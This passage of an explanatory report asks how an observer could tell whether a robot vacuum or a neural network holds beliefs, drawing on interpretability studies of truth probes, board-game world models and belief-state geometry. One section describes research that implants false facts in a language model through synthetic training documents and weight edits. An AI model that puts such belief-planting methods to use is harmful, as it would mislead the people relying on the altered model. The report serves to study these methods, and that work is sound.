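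Mutual information is too weak a test, since almost everything has some with its surroundings. In a summary that Flint endorsed, Rohin Shah gives the example of a rock. Light bouncing off nearby objects disturbs the rock's electrons, so the rock carries information about those objects. By the same reasoning, the vacuum's plastic casing carries information about the kitchen door. Counting only digital memory would exclude the rock and the casing, but a video camera left running would then count as knowing far more than a person.

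One reader accepted that the rock has knowledge, and proposed a separate notion of knowledge that something can act on. The reader's example was a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The information is present in a sense, but nobody can use it to decide anything. The proposed test is how much work it takes to get from the state to the fact, which is also a reason to prefer linear probes. A linear probe would almost certainly fail on the casing and the hashes, and probably on the raw video.

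Flint also considered defining knowledge by its effect on action, but found a problem with that too. If a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, this definition implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, which seems strange. This matters to him in practice because he would like to learn what the vacuum understands about psychology before it acts on that understanding.

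A docked vacuum is in a similar position to the ship, because its record of the door isn't guiding anything at that moment. The requirement that a belief guide action should therefore apply to what the vacuum would do if it set out for the kitchen. An unused record could then still be a belief, but the disturbed electrons in the casing could not, because the planner can't access them.

### Probes that looked for truth

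Truth probes for language models passed a sensible check before they failed on negated sentences, so passing one check doesn't show that a probe is reliable. For that check, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) followed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had collected thousands of simple true and false sentences on topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training.

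On a Meta model with 33 billion parameters, the probes did well on scientific facts they had not been trained on, but got only 37 to 41% of the negated versions right, which is worse than chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes were partly ignoring it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised the score to only 53 to 60%.

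A method by Burns and colleagues uses no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation, and looks for a probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, make this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises answers near 0.5. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, their probes satisfied both terms almost perfectly, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57%. At two of the three layers they examined, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.97 or more and sentences with "not" 0.04 or less, regardless of whether the sentences were true. In the same way, a probe trained only to give opposite answers for "the kitchen door is open" and "the kitchen door is shut" could be responding to the wording.

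These figures come from one model and two kinds of probe in 2023, so they don't measure how well such probes work in 2026. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the failures led other researchers to look for patterns that hold across negations and combinations of sentences. The truth classifiers that Kaiser and Enderby used in 2026 had a different safeguard, the training runs in which the model had to give a fixed answer. Better training sentences can rule out particular mistakes, but people can only label sentences whose truth they already know. For those sentences, "true", "true and widely believed" and "true and easy to check online" can all give the same labels.

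### When the door and the record disagree

A probe that reports the state of the world accurately may still misreport what the system represents. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is reliably wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly. Similarly, a fault might reverse a vacuum's record of the door, so that the planner treats the doorway as clear whenever the door is shut. A probe trained on the door's real position would learn to undo the reversal, and would correctly report "shut" while the vacuum planned a route through the doorway.

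A 2023 paper by Harding gives three conditions for when a pattern in a network represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe with good controls can establish the first condition. Showing that the system uses the pattern requires intervening on the state, but the observer can look for misrepresentation without intervening, by choosing cases where the vacuum's internal record is expected to be wrong.

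Suppose the vacuum passes the kitchen door and returns to its dock on 100 evenings, and on 50 of them someone moves the door once the vacuum can no longer see it. If a probe reads a record of the last visit, its output should match the position the vacuum found on nearly all 100 evenings, and so be wrong about the door's current position on about 50. If its output matches the current position even on the evenings when someone moved the door, the network must be getting information some other way, perhaps from the sound of the door or a change in the light. The observer would then have found a detector for the door's current position, and would still have to look for a memory of its position at the last visit.

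## Testing whether the state anticipates what comes next

Suppose an observer has found a record in the vacuum's memory that matches the state of the kitchen door when the vacuum last encountered it. The next step is to check whether the record implies anything about future readings.

A bumper switch registers contact only when it happens, but the stored floor plan implies, before the laser fires, that it will measure four metres through the kitchen doorway.

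### Writing down the prediction first

With the vacuum in the hallway facing the kitchen doorway, the observer stops the program just before a reading arrives and copies the internal state. A copy made a moment later could already contain that reading.

The observer then works out the next sensor reading implied by the copied state and writes it down. In a mapping vacuum, the observer can calculate this from the floor plan, the stored position and the sensor model. If the vacuum runs on a trained network, the observer has to train a probe on other runs to predict the next reading from the state, with the usual controls. The program then resumes, and the observer compares the actual reading with the prediction.

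A correct prediction means little if a simpler rule would have made it too. The simplest rule is to predict that each distance reading will be the same as the last. A lidar scans the room several times a second, so this is nearly right most of the time. It fails when the robot passes the end of a wall and the measured distance jumps from half a metre to four metres, which could be predicted from the floor plan.

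A stronger rule is to predict the same reading as the last time the robot was there. This usually agrees with the record of the door, since a door that was open last time gave a clear reading. But suppose the vacuum's estimate that the door is shut is 0.10, a cat crosses the doorway and causes one blocked reading, and the vacuum then leaves. The rule now predicts a blocked reading, but the estimate has only risen to 0.33, so the state still makes a clear reading slightly more likely than a blocked one (0.57). The observer should also try predicting the usual reading at that hour, in case the household keeps regular habits. Only the readings where the state and these rules disagree count.

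### A false record should predict badly

The prediction is a probability, so the observer can score it by the *surprise* of the reading that arrives. Surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability predicted from the state for that reading. It is zero bits when p is 1, one bit when p is ½, and two bits when p is ¼.

The vacuum's sensor gives a blocked reading with probability 0.9 if the door is shut and 0.2 if it is open. At an estimate of 0.10,

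p(blocked) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.27,

so a blocked reading carries −log₂ 0.27 = 1.89 bits. As blocked readings raise the estimate to 0.33, 0.69 and then 0.91, the surprise of the next one falls to 1.21, 0.55 and 0.26 bits. At 0.91, the probability of a blocked reading is 0.84. The door was shut throughout and the readings were identical, so the fall in surprise comes entirely from the state.

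If the record is true, a good prediction could come from the record or from some undetected signal about the door. Cases where the record is false help distinguish these two sources. The table gives the average surprise per reading if the observer restores the copied state each time, so that the record can't correct itself.

| Record | Door now | Probability of "blocked" implied by the record | Average surprise |
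|---|---|---|---|
| Open (0.10) | Open | 0.27 | 0.74 bits |
| Open (0.10) | Shut | 0.27 | 1.75 bits |
| Shut (0.91) | Shut | 0.84 | 0.49 bits |
| Shut (0.91) | Open | 0.84 | 2.15 bits |

A guesser who always gave each reading a 50% chance would have an average loss of exactly one bit. Predictions based on a true record have a lower average loss than that, and predictions based on a false record have a higher one. So if someone shuts the door without the vacuum detecting it, bad predictions would suggest that the vacuum is relying on its record. If it predicts "blocked" while the door is still recorded as "open", the prediction is following the world and not the record.

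This test works best soon after the door has moved. If the program allows for people moving doors, its estimate may have drifted from 0.10 to 0.33 after eight hours on the dock, and a blocked reading then carries only 1.21 bits.

### What an error changes in a mapping vacuum

*Prediction error* is the difference between the reading the state implied and the reading the sensor gave. If the floor plan implies a distance of four metres and the laser measures one, the error is three metres. The robot may not be where its program places it, the floor plan may be out of date, or something such as a cat may be blocking the laser.

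The pattern of errors across beams helps to tell these apart. If the wall on the left is ten centimetres closer than predicted and the wall on the right is ten centimetres further away, the robot has probably drifted left, and the program should correct its position. If every beam matches its prediction except those through the doorway, the position is probably right and the program should change the cells in the doorway. If a short reading appears only once, the program should barely change the floor plan. Correcting for the wrong cause can create new errors. For example, the program could move the robot's estimated position to account for a shut door, and then draw later readings in the wrong place.

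Averaging the prediction error over the whole scan can hide a wrong prediction about a door. A lidar that takes one reading per degree sends about 44 of its 360 beams through an 80-centimetre doorway one metre away. If the robot predicts an open door and the door is shut, those readings are about three metres shorter than predicted, but the average error over the scan is only 0.37 metres. A robot that had misjudged its position could produce the same average with the door open, so the observer should score the doorway beams separately.

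### Estimates inside networks that predict symbols

A trained network has no entry labelled "door", and it isn't obvious that learning to predict would give it anything like an estimate. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated the training sequences with hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The network receives only the symbols. An ideal observer who knew how the process worked would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol with the Bayes filter. They call this set of probabilities a "belief state", but in this report's terms it is an estimate. The divisor in their update formula is the probability of the symbol that arrived, just as 0.27 was the probability of the blocked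 reading.

If there are three hidden states, each possible estimate is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the ideal observer's estimates form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from 64 of its activations to the triangle. The same fractal emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which estimate went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre.

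In Mess3, though, anyone who knows the probabilities of the next symbol can work out the estimate, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Observing it can lead to 36 distinct estimates, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the ideal estimates (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The close match appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the network's layers.

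A network trained only to predict the next symbol can still keep distinctions that don't affect that symbol, because they can affect its later predictions. For example, one of the paper's simpler processes repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Whether the first two symbols an observer sees are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that must be 0 in the first case, and is 1 three times out of four in the second.

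A docked vacuum is in the same position. Its next laser reading will show the hallway wall whether the vacuum has recorded the kitchen door as open or shut, so an observer who checked only that reading would find no anticipation about the kitchen. The observer has to look for a prediction of what the laser will read when the vacuum reaches the doorway.

These were toy processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses its estimates to make updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, attributes the updating to a constrained version of Bayes' rule, carried out by the network's attention mechanism. Some sequences are easiest to predict with the mathematics of quantum states. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*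 (2025) found that activations matched those states better than they matched an approximation in ordinary probabilities, so an observer who looks only for ordinary probabilities can miss an estimate.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two interacting processes and found a separate estimate for each inside the models. They then replaced the estimate for one process with one from a different sequence. The swap closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the ideal one for the new estimate. As in the test with the shut door, the symbols supported one prediction and the altered state another, and the output followed the state. They couldn't steer the predictions this way for every process.

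Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models to six open language models that nobody had trained on such processes. Linear probes recovered the ideal estimates with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. One of the models typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. But for two of the four families of processes, its activations held information about the estimate that could not be obtained from the next-letter probabilities. The researchers had picked fairly predictable processes, and the smallest model often did no better than a rule using one letter.

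The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on natural-looking text with a hidden eight-valued variable, and the model kept a noisier version of the ideal observer's estimate. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for estimates that nobody had planted and found one candidate that both prediction and intervention supported.

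All of these networks had learned to predict their input. The results make it plausible that a vacuum's network would hold an estimate of the door if its training had included predicting laser readings. They are weaker evidence about a network trained only to keep floors clean.

### Prediction error on impossible scenes

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by timing how long they look at an ordinary event and at an impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. V-JEPA learns by predicting an encoded summary of the hidden parts of a video rather than every pixel.

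The researchers gave V-JEPA the start of a video, had it predict the encoding of the next frames, and measured how far the prediction was from the encoding of the actual frames. The videos came in pairs, one possible and one impossible, that differed in one event. In the impossible video of one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and doesn't come out the other side. V-JEPA got a pair right if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

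V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple scenes, but only 66% and 62% on two other sets. Untrained networks scored near 50% on most kinds of event but 58% on scenes in which an object has or lacks support, which means that something other than physics partly revealed the answer. A smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on those scenes. Training brought no significant gain on solidity or collisions. The scores are best cases, since Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its highest score.

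V-JEPA works on clips of three or four seconds. *IntPhys 2* (2025) examined a scene in which a ball should reappear after almost 200 frames out of sight. The model's prediction error was no higher when the ball didn't reappear than when it did. A vacuum's record of the kitchen door has to last much longer than these clips, for hours.

A higher total error can also lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when the impossible event becomes visible and measured the error there separately. For a partly trained model, the total error and this local error led to different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs. The total error was right in 19 of those, and the local error was right in the other 24, where error from the rest of the picture outweighed it. In a laser scan, the error on the doorway beams should likewise be measured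 separately.

### Davidson on surprise

The philosopher Donald Davidson would have denied that a vacuum or a video network can be surprised. Notes from the Wired retells his example of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket, checks, and finds none. Davidson held that to be surprised, this person must notice the contrast between what they believed and what turned out to be so, not just change their belief. That requires the idea that a belief can be false, and therefore the concept of belief. He thought that having any beliefs requires this concept too, and that only creatures with language have it, so animals have no beliefs.

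*Donald Davidson*, a university course page, illustrates Davidson's argument with male wasps that try to mate with an orchid shaped like a female wasp. On this account, the wasp has no belief because it just does what it does, whereas a man in a similar situation could discover that he had been mistaken.

The philosopher Adina Roskies replies in *Davidson's Master Argument* that this depends on what it means to have the concept of belief. If it means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, children may not have the concept until about age four, yet two-year-olds plainly have beliefs and talk about them. Davidson more likely meant only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. She argues that this doesn't require language. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen, and they looked longer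 when the screen dropped to reveal only one toy. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. Roskies suggests that a creature understands the difference between belief and reality if it compares what it expected with what it sees and gives priority to its senses.

Her reply succeeds against the claim about language, but its standard is so low that a mapping vacuum might meet it. The vacuum compares an expected distance of four metres with a measured distance of one metre, and after three blocked readings it goes by the sensor instead of the record. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that the vacuum has a concept of belief should also doubt that looking times show that infants have one.

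Davidson could answer that the vacuum replaces 0.10 with 0.91 and keeps no record of having been wrong. A designer could easily add one by having the program count how often its door records turn out to be false and adjust its hourly drift accordingly. The vacuum would then have a record about its own records, though a single counter falls far short of the concept Davidson had in mind.

It seems better to drop the requirement. Melis and Monsó, in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, distinguish responding to reasons for a belief from reflecting on those reasons, and argue that many animals can do the first. The definition of belief used here requires only a response to evidence, which the vacuum can give without ever being surprised in Davidson's sense. The 1.89 bits measure how improbable a reading was, not a feeling of surprise.

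### Who calculates the expected reading

In the door example, the observer worked out those 1.89 bits. The Bayes filter calculates 0.27, but only after the blocked reading has arrived, when it needs a total to divide by. A common shortcut avoids that calculation by storing the logarithm of the odds (−3.17 for odds of 1:9), then adding 2.17 for each blocked reading and subtracting 3 for each clear one. The estimates are the same, but no number in memory ever gives the probability of the next reading.

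The same vacuum may well calculate other expectations itself, such as the wall distances it compares with each scan to find its position. V-JEPA is an intermediate case, because the network calculates the prediction but only the researchers calculate the error during the test. An infant who looks longer when the toy is missing is responding to the mismatch.

If an expectation that only the observer can calculate were enough, a paper floor plan would qualify, because anyone with a ruler can work out from it that the beam should travel four metres. But requiring the machine to calculate every expected reading in advance would be too strict. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, someone can believe that the building is 120 metres tall before working out when the bowling ball will land. The shortcut with logarithms also gives the planner the same estimates as the full filter,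 so it would be strange if only one of the two programs could have beliefs.

A reasonable middle course is to require that the machine itself correct the record when readings contradict it. A paper plan fails this requirement because it stays the same however many beams come back short. To check the vacuum, the observer can keep the program running after the first blocked reading and calculate the implied probability of another after each one. That probability should rise from 0.27 to 0.43, then 0.68, then 0.84. If it is still 0.27 after ten blocked readings, the vacuum isn't using its readings to correct the record, and only the observer has the expectation.

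## Changing the state to test whether it guides action

The vacuum's record of the kitchen door might match the door's last known position, imply the right sensor readings and change when those readings don't occur, yet have no effect on where the vacuum drives. An observer has to change the record to find out whether it affects the vacuum's route. An *intervention* changes part of the internal state directly while the sensor input stays the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from the change.

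Watching the vacuum isn't enough to tell whether its floor plan guides its route, because one event can change both. Suppose the vacuum reaches a shut door, marks the doorway as blocked on its floor plan, and separately switches to a stored list of turns that avoids the doorway. It then takes the long way round whenever the floor plan shows the doorway as blocked, even though the program that picks the route never reads the floor plan. Opening or shutting the door would change both the floor plan and the route, but editing only the floor plan would leave the route unchanged.

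### When the vacuum should take the long way round

Suppose the kitchen has a second entrance through the dining room. From the dock, the route through the kitchen door is 4 metres and the detour is 9 metres. If the vacuum tries the direct route and finds the door shut, it drives 3 metres to the door, 3 metres back and then 9 metres round, which makes 15 metres in all. If p is its estimate that the door is shut, the expected length of the direct route in metres is

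4(1 − p) + 15p = 4 + 11p.

A vacuum that minimises expected distance should take the detour when this exceeds 9, which happens when p is above 5/11, or about 0.45.

While the vacuum is docked, the observer saves its memory, which includes an estimate of 0.10. The observer then changes only that number and sends the vacuum to the kitchen. The first turn out of the hallway shows which route the vacuum has picked. Later turns are less useful because the sensor readings differ once the routes separate. The observer then restores the saved memory and tries another value.

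| Estimate that the door is shut | Expected length of the direct route | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (unedited) | 5.1 m | Direct |
| 0.33 | 7.6 m | Direct |
| 0.40 | 8.4 m | Direct |
| 0.50 | 9.5 m | Detour |
| 0.70 | 11.7 m | Detour |

A single large edit would be weaker evidence. If the observer changed 0.10 to 0.95 and the vacuum took the detour, it might have done so because any disturbance to its memory makes it fall back on a default route. The observer can test this by setting the number to 0.33, which more than triples the estimate but should not change the route, and to 0.70, which should change it. A program that only reacted to tampering would respond the same way to both edits.

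Values closer to 0.45 make the test stricter. If the vacuum's switching point were a random number between 0.10 and 1, it would lie between 0.40 and 0.50 only about one time in nine. The observer can also lengthen the detour to 12 metres and let the vacuum map it. The expected length of the direct route is then 4 + 14p, and the switching point rises to 0.57. At an estimate of 0.50, the vacuum should now switch back to the direct route. If it does, that would suggest the planner treats the number as a probability and weighs it against distance, though other descriptions of what the number means might still fit.

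Many planners are cruder and treat a doorway as impassable above some fixed value, such as 0.65. A vacuum with such a planner would switch to the detour at 0.65, however long the detour was. The record would still guide the vacuum, but only by whether it was above or below that value. The observer should write down the expected switching point before the test, because it is easy to think of a planner afterwards that fits almost any result.

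Two simple controls are also worth running. Overwriting 0.10 with 0.10 checks that saving and restarting the memory doesn't itself change the robot's behavior. Changing the stored value for the bathroom door to 0.70 shouldn't affect the trip to the kitchen. If the program makes any random choices, the observer has to repeat every condition several times.

In a real occupancy grid, the edit also has to mark enough cells as blocked to close the doorway. If it marks only one cell at the edge, a 75-centimetre gap remains, and the vacuum may drive through it.

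### Obstacles and no-go zones

The owner can produce the same detour by drawing a no-go zone across the doorway in the app. But a no-go zone is an instruction and leaves the floor plan unchanged, as with the phantom rooms behind mirrors. Similarly, a person who stays out of a room takes the same route whether they think it is locked or somebody told them to keep out.

The vacuum should respond to evidence differently when it estimates that the door is probably shut than when its owner has drawn a no-go zone. Suppose the observer sets the estimate to 0.95 while the door is open, then carries the vacuum to where its laser reaches the doorway. The odds that the door is shut start at 19:1, and each clear reading divides them by eight. The first clear reading lowers the estimate to 0.70 and the second to 0.23, so the vacuum should return to the direct route. With a no-go zone, it should keep avoiding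 the doorway however many clear readings it gets.

An observer who wants to test a belief must therefore edit the mapped obstacle. Drawing a no-go zone only tests whether the vacuum obeys.

### Editing a board that the network never saw

An edit can test whether a system uses a state only if the observer can work out what the edit should change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is easy for grammar. After the word "people", a language model is likely to predict "are", and editing its representation of the word from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. The effects of editing a belief are harder to work out because they also depend on the model's aims. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine which moves are legal on the edited board.

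In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. For another copy, they left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games. That copy's predictions were illegal 0.02% of the time, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

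The researchers trained probes to decode the board from the model's activations. They then adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, such as from a white disc to a black one, while the list of moves stayed the same. If the model used this record of the board, it should predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. The researchers counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored predictions made without the edit against the edited board. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never reach the edited board, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. No game in the training data could have led to those boards, so the model can't have been recalling a game that matched the edit.

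These probes had to be nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes could work with different labels. Linear probes trained to distinguish black, white and empty squares were right about 75% of the time, but those trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, were right more than 99% of the time. This made a simpler edit possible. The researchers could flip a disc by adding one of the probe's vectors to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. A vacuum's network might also record "the way ahead is blocked" rather than "the kitchen door is shut", and a probe trained on the names of doors could miss it.

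Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello moves all learned the layout of the board, so the result isn't limited to one network.

Like the vacuum with the door, Othello-GPT has to keep track of a board it can't perceive. But it only predicts legal moves and doesn't play to win, so these edits show that its record of the board guides its predictions, not that the record serves a goal.

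### Sending an agent the long way round

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most similar to the one with the two routes, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent was a trained network with no built-in model of the game. Its memory had three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

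Linear probes could decode from those numbers whether the agent would later step onto a given square and, if so, from which direction. Other probes decoded where it would push the boxes. The researchers built levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without edits, it took the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never stepped onto" to the memory of squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. They did not change the board the agent observed. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long path and still solved the level.

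They tried this on 200 levels, all rotated or reflected versions of 25 designs. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long path in 90 to 99% of cases. With random vectors of about the same size, it did so in 28 to 34%, though results varied widely between random vectors. Without this control, someone could have mistaken a 30% success rate for evidence of a plan. Similar edits made the agent push a box along a longer route in 56, 73 and 81% of cases in the three layers, compared with 32, 31 and 4% for random vectors.

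Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels that the agent failed every time unless it could pause before moving. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocks the way to another box. Editing the agent's state to mark the mouth of the corridor as a square it would step onto, or to mark the first box as one to push aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is especially good evidence because random damage might well send an agent the wrong way but is unlikely to make it better at a puzzle. However, changing the plan for the box in the agent's second layer did no better than adding random vectors.

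The edited numbers represent what the agent is going to do, so they are more like an intention than a belief about a door. The agent also sees the whole board at every step. The experiment shows how to test whether a stored state guides movement, but to test for a belief, the observer would have to repeat it with a record of something out of sight.

### Facts that should affect more than one task

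A belief should affect every decision it bears on. If an experimenter changes the vacuum's record of a door on its route to the kitchen to "shut", the vacuum should take the detour both to and from the kitchen, and its estimate of the remaining cleaning time should rise. If only the first trip changes, the edit may have altered a stored route instead of the vacuum's information about the door.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether false facts spread in this way in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers used three methods to implant the facts. The first was a persuasive instruction in the prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changed the model's weights to replace one association with another. The third trained the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages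 mixed with 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true.

They then set tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, or describing safety rules or estimating a maintenance budget for a bakery. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out the ambiguous answers. The false facts generally influenced these answers after prompting and after training on documents, except for the most blatant falsehoods. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others.

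The researchers challenged both the prompted models and the document-trained models. In one test, they told the models to answer from first principles because their training had included something false. In another, a second model argued with them for four turns. The document-trained models mostly kept to the implanted fact, while the prompted ones often abandoned it. A prompt is like a no-go zone in that it can produce the right behaviour across several tasks without changing the underlying record. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept facts from a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the facts after several turns of push-back.

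Keeping a position when challenged is not always a sign of belief, however, because a belief should respond to evidence, and the second model in the debates pointed out real contradictions. A vacuum that kept recording a door as shut after ten clear readings showed it was open would be a weaker case of belief than one that changed its record. The debates help distinguish a fact the model has absorbed from one it is merely going along with, but they don't measure whether it changes its answer for good reasons.

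Ordinary truth probes didn't distinguish prompted models from document-trained ones. For both, they mostly classified the implanted statements as true and the original facts as false. One model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Training on documents also changes weights throughout the network, so these results don't locate the state that guides the answers. They do show how widely a belief's effects should spread, and an observer can use the same standard after making a more precise edit to a vacuum.

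### Edits that mislead

A strong edit can put a network into a state it would never enter on its own. Suppose the observer adds a huge "shut" pattern to the 300 numbers in a vacuum's memory, and the vacuum starts turning in circles. It no longer takes the direct route, but for reasons unrelated to the door. In the Sokoban experiments, vectors that were too weak had little effect, and those that were too strong succeeded less often. Editing more squares along the long path helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones.

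The observer should therefore increase the strength gradually, look for a range in which the route changes but the vacuum otherwise drives normally, and compare the results with those of random changes of the same size. Copying the relevant numbers from a run in which the vacuum found the door shut may be safer still. Each copied number then has a realistic value, though the combination with the rest of the memory may still be new. Replacing the whole memory, as in the transplants between blind navigation agents, would keep the combination realistic but wouldn't show which part mattered.

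An edit may also change behavior that has nothing to do with the door. If the altered pattern actually means "battery low", the vacuum might avoid the kitchen to stay near its dock. It would then avoid other distant rooms too, so the observer should include trips that don't pass through the kitchen doorway. Editing in the opposite direction also helps. If the vacuum has recorded an open door as shut, changing the record to "open" should restore the direct route, which a general disturbance is unlikely to do.

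Deleting parts of a system makes this problem worse. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers understand completely. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game.

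Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game needs an operation that another doesn't. Similarly, deleting a number from the vacuum's memory might keep it out of the kitchen because the program needs that number to calculate left turns. A deletion shows only that the vacuum needs something there. Replacing 0.10 with 0.33 and then 0.70 tests what the number means, because the observer can predict a different result for each value.

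Jonas and Kording suggest that their deletions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running whole games. For the vacuum, this means comparing trips that differ only in whether they depend on the kitchen door. An observer who tries every number in memory also has to allow for chance. If the vacuum's driving varies a little from run to run, and each test has a 5% rate of false alarms, testing 300 numbers will flag about 15 as door numbers even if none has anything to do with the door. The observer should retest the flagged numbers on new trips.

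Finally, an edit may seem to have no effect because another part of the system undoes it. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer of Othello-GPT, the next layer could restore the original because it still had access to information from earlier moves, so they had to repeat the edit at every later layer. A vacuum might likewise reload its floor plan from the maker's server just before it leaves the dock. The observer can check for this by reading the record again when the planner uses it.

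The system may also have a second way to reach the same decision. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where Nanda and colleagues could decode the complete board. They suggest that it uses simpler shortcuts once few empty squares remain. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

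A vacuum could keep both a floor plan and a list of which rooms connect. If the observer marks the doorway as blocked on the floor plan and the route stays the same, the planner may be relying on the list. Editing the list alone, and then both records together, would help test this. If the vacuum takes the detour only when both records are edited, either unedited record is enough to send it through the doorway.

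## How many different beliefs the same state can be said to hold

If editing the vacuum's record of the kitchen door changes its route, the record guides what the vacuum does. But the memory contains only numbers, and the observer decided that one of them means "the door is probably shut". Another observer might interpret the same number as a different belief and still explain everything the program does with it.

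### Turning memory states into beliefs

An *interpretation map* is an observer's rule that assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out a condition the map must meet. The observer first chooses a model, which specifies the hidden facts that the machine reasons about, how they change, and what sensor readings they produce. The map then assigns each internal state a probability distribution over those facts. When a reading moves the machine to a new state, the new state's distribution must match the result of updating the old state's distribution on that reading by Bayes' rule.

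The program that stores the logarithm of the odds that the kitchen door is shut starts at −3.17. On the plain interpretation, a stored number L means odds of 2ᴸ to 1, so −3.17 means odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10. This interpretation meets the condition for the vacuum's usual sensor, which gives a blocked reading with probability 0.9 when the door is shut and 0.2 when it is open.

Another observer could square the odds, so that −3.17 means 1:81, or a probability of 0.012. Each blocked reading then multiplies the odds by 20.25 instead of 4.5, and each clear one divides them by 64 instead of 8. Those factors are right for a more accurate sensor that gives a blocked reading with probability 0.985 when the door is shut and 0.049 when it is open. The squared interpretation therefore meets the condition after any series of readings, just as the plain one does. We can't tell from how the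 number changes whether the vacuum gives a shut door a 10% chance or a 1.2% chance. A third observer could even swap "open" and "shut", and assume that open doors usually block the beam.

Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine can have several consistent interpretations and that its internal dynamics can't distinguish them. They leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could distinguish them.

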